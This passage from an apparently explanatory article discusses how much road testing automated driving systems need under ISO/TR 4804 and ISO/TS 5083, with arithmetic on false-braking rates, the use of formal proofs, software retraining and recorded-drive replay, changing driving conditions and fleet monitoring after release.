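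The white paper nevertheless considered it appropriate to do "at least a similar amount" of road testing for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. For a motorway system that drives at up to 130 km/h, this meant several million kilometres. The companies proposed to make up the difference with simulation, scenario-based tests, tests of individual components and monitoring after release. They also doubted that distance was a sensible measure for functions such as automated parking.

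This advice appears to have entered ISO's documents. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 (ISO, 2020) has a section titled "Quantity and quality of testing", as does the white paper. Its successor, ISO/TS 5083, is a technical specification for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Betschinske and colleagues quote a November 2024 draft that recommends "a similar amount" of test driving for Level 3 as for Level 2, without the words "at least".

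ISO published the final version of ISO/TS 5083 in April 2025. Its main clauses set out requirements and recommendations for defining risk acceptance criteria and for validation. But it classes a quantitative criterion and the computation of collision rates as "example solutions", and its examples for verification and validation are in Annex H, which is informative. If the final version kept the sentence about Level 3 in that annex, the distance is a suggestion, not a required minimum. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025, so it may change soon.

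The 2024 draft of ISO/TS 5083 defines verification as determining whether an object meets its specified safety requirements, and validation as determining whether the vehicle is safe in its intended environment. A note adds that this environment need not be the same as the operational design domain. These definitions suggest that a proof over a declared domain belongs to verification, so a manufacturer that offered one in place of test driving would still need evidence about the intended environment.

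A team would be most tempted to rely on a proof at these levels. With a criterion of one event per 100 million kilometres, proving 99% of exposure would cut the confined test from 300 million kilometres to 3 million. But the margin for error is small. If unlisted conditions invalidate the proof for 1% of the driving that the team counts as proved, 0.99% of all driving has neither a valid proof nor test evidence, which is about as much as the 1% that the team tests.

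### New software on the same roads

A test drive provides evidence about the software version that was running in the car. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can significantly alter its behaviour, so results from an earlier version may no longer be representative. For example, one software release made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses.

For ordinary software, BMW Group and its co-authors recommend tracing each change to the functions it affects and concentrating new tests there. This works less well for a retrained neural network, because training can alter every parameter. A team can rerun the verifier on the new network without driving, but the verified region may shrink. If *c* falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the team has no proof for the lost 5% and, if it drove only in conditions the earlier proof didn't cover, no test kilometres there either. An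 ordinary drive of 3 million kilometres would have included 150,000 kilometres in those conditions.

A team can also replay its recordings through the new software. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this can replace a separate road test after each change, provided that the replay is validated and only the software has changed. A different camera, or the same camera in a different position, requires a new drive. If engineers retrain the network until it no longer brakes falsely on the recorded roads, a replay without false braking is weaker evidence about other roads, because the result is partly due to that training.

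Changes in driving conditions can undermine the estimate even if the software stays the same. Suppose the team has shown that the car brakes falsely at most once per 100,000 kilometres in the unproved conditions, which make up 10% of driving. If a wet winter or a new route planner raises that share to 20%, the upper limit on the overall rate doubles to two per million kilometres, and the team no longer has evidence that the car meets the criterion. Clause 13 of ISO 21448, on the period after release, covers such changes.

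Cars already on the road can supply new evidence quickly. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 12,000 kilometres a year covers 3 million kilometres in less than a day, in whatever weather and dirt the owners encounter. No test programme could come close to that rate, but the manufacturer has to recognise false braking events, and customers bear the risk in the meantime.

The benchmark can also become stricter, because it is based on the rate of rear-end collisions, which should fall as more cars brake automatically. If that rate halved, the next model would need 6 million kilometres without a false braking to pass the same test.
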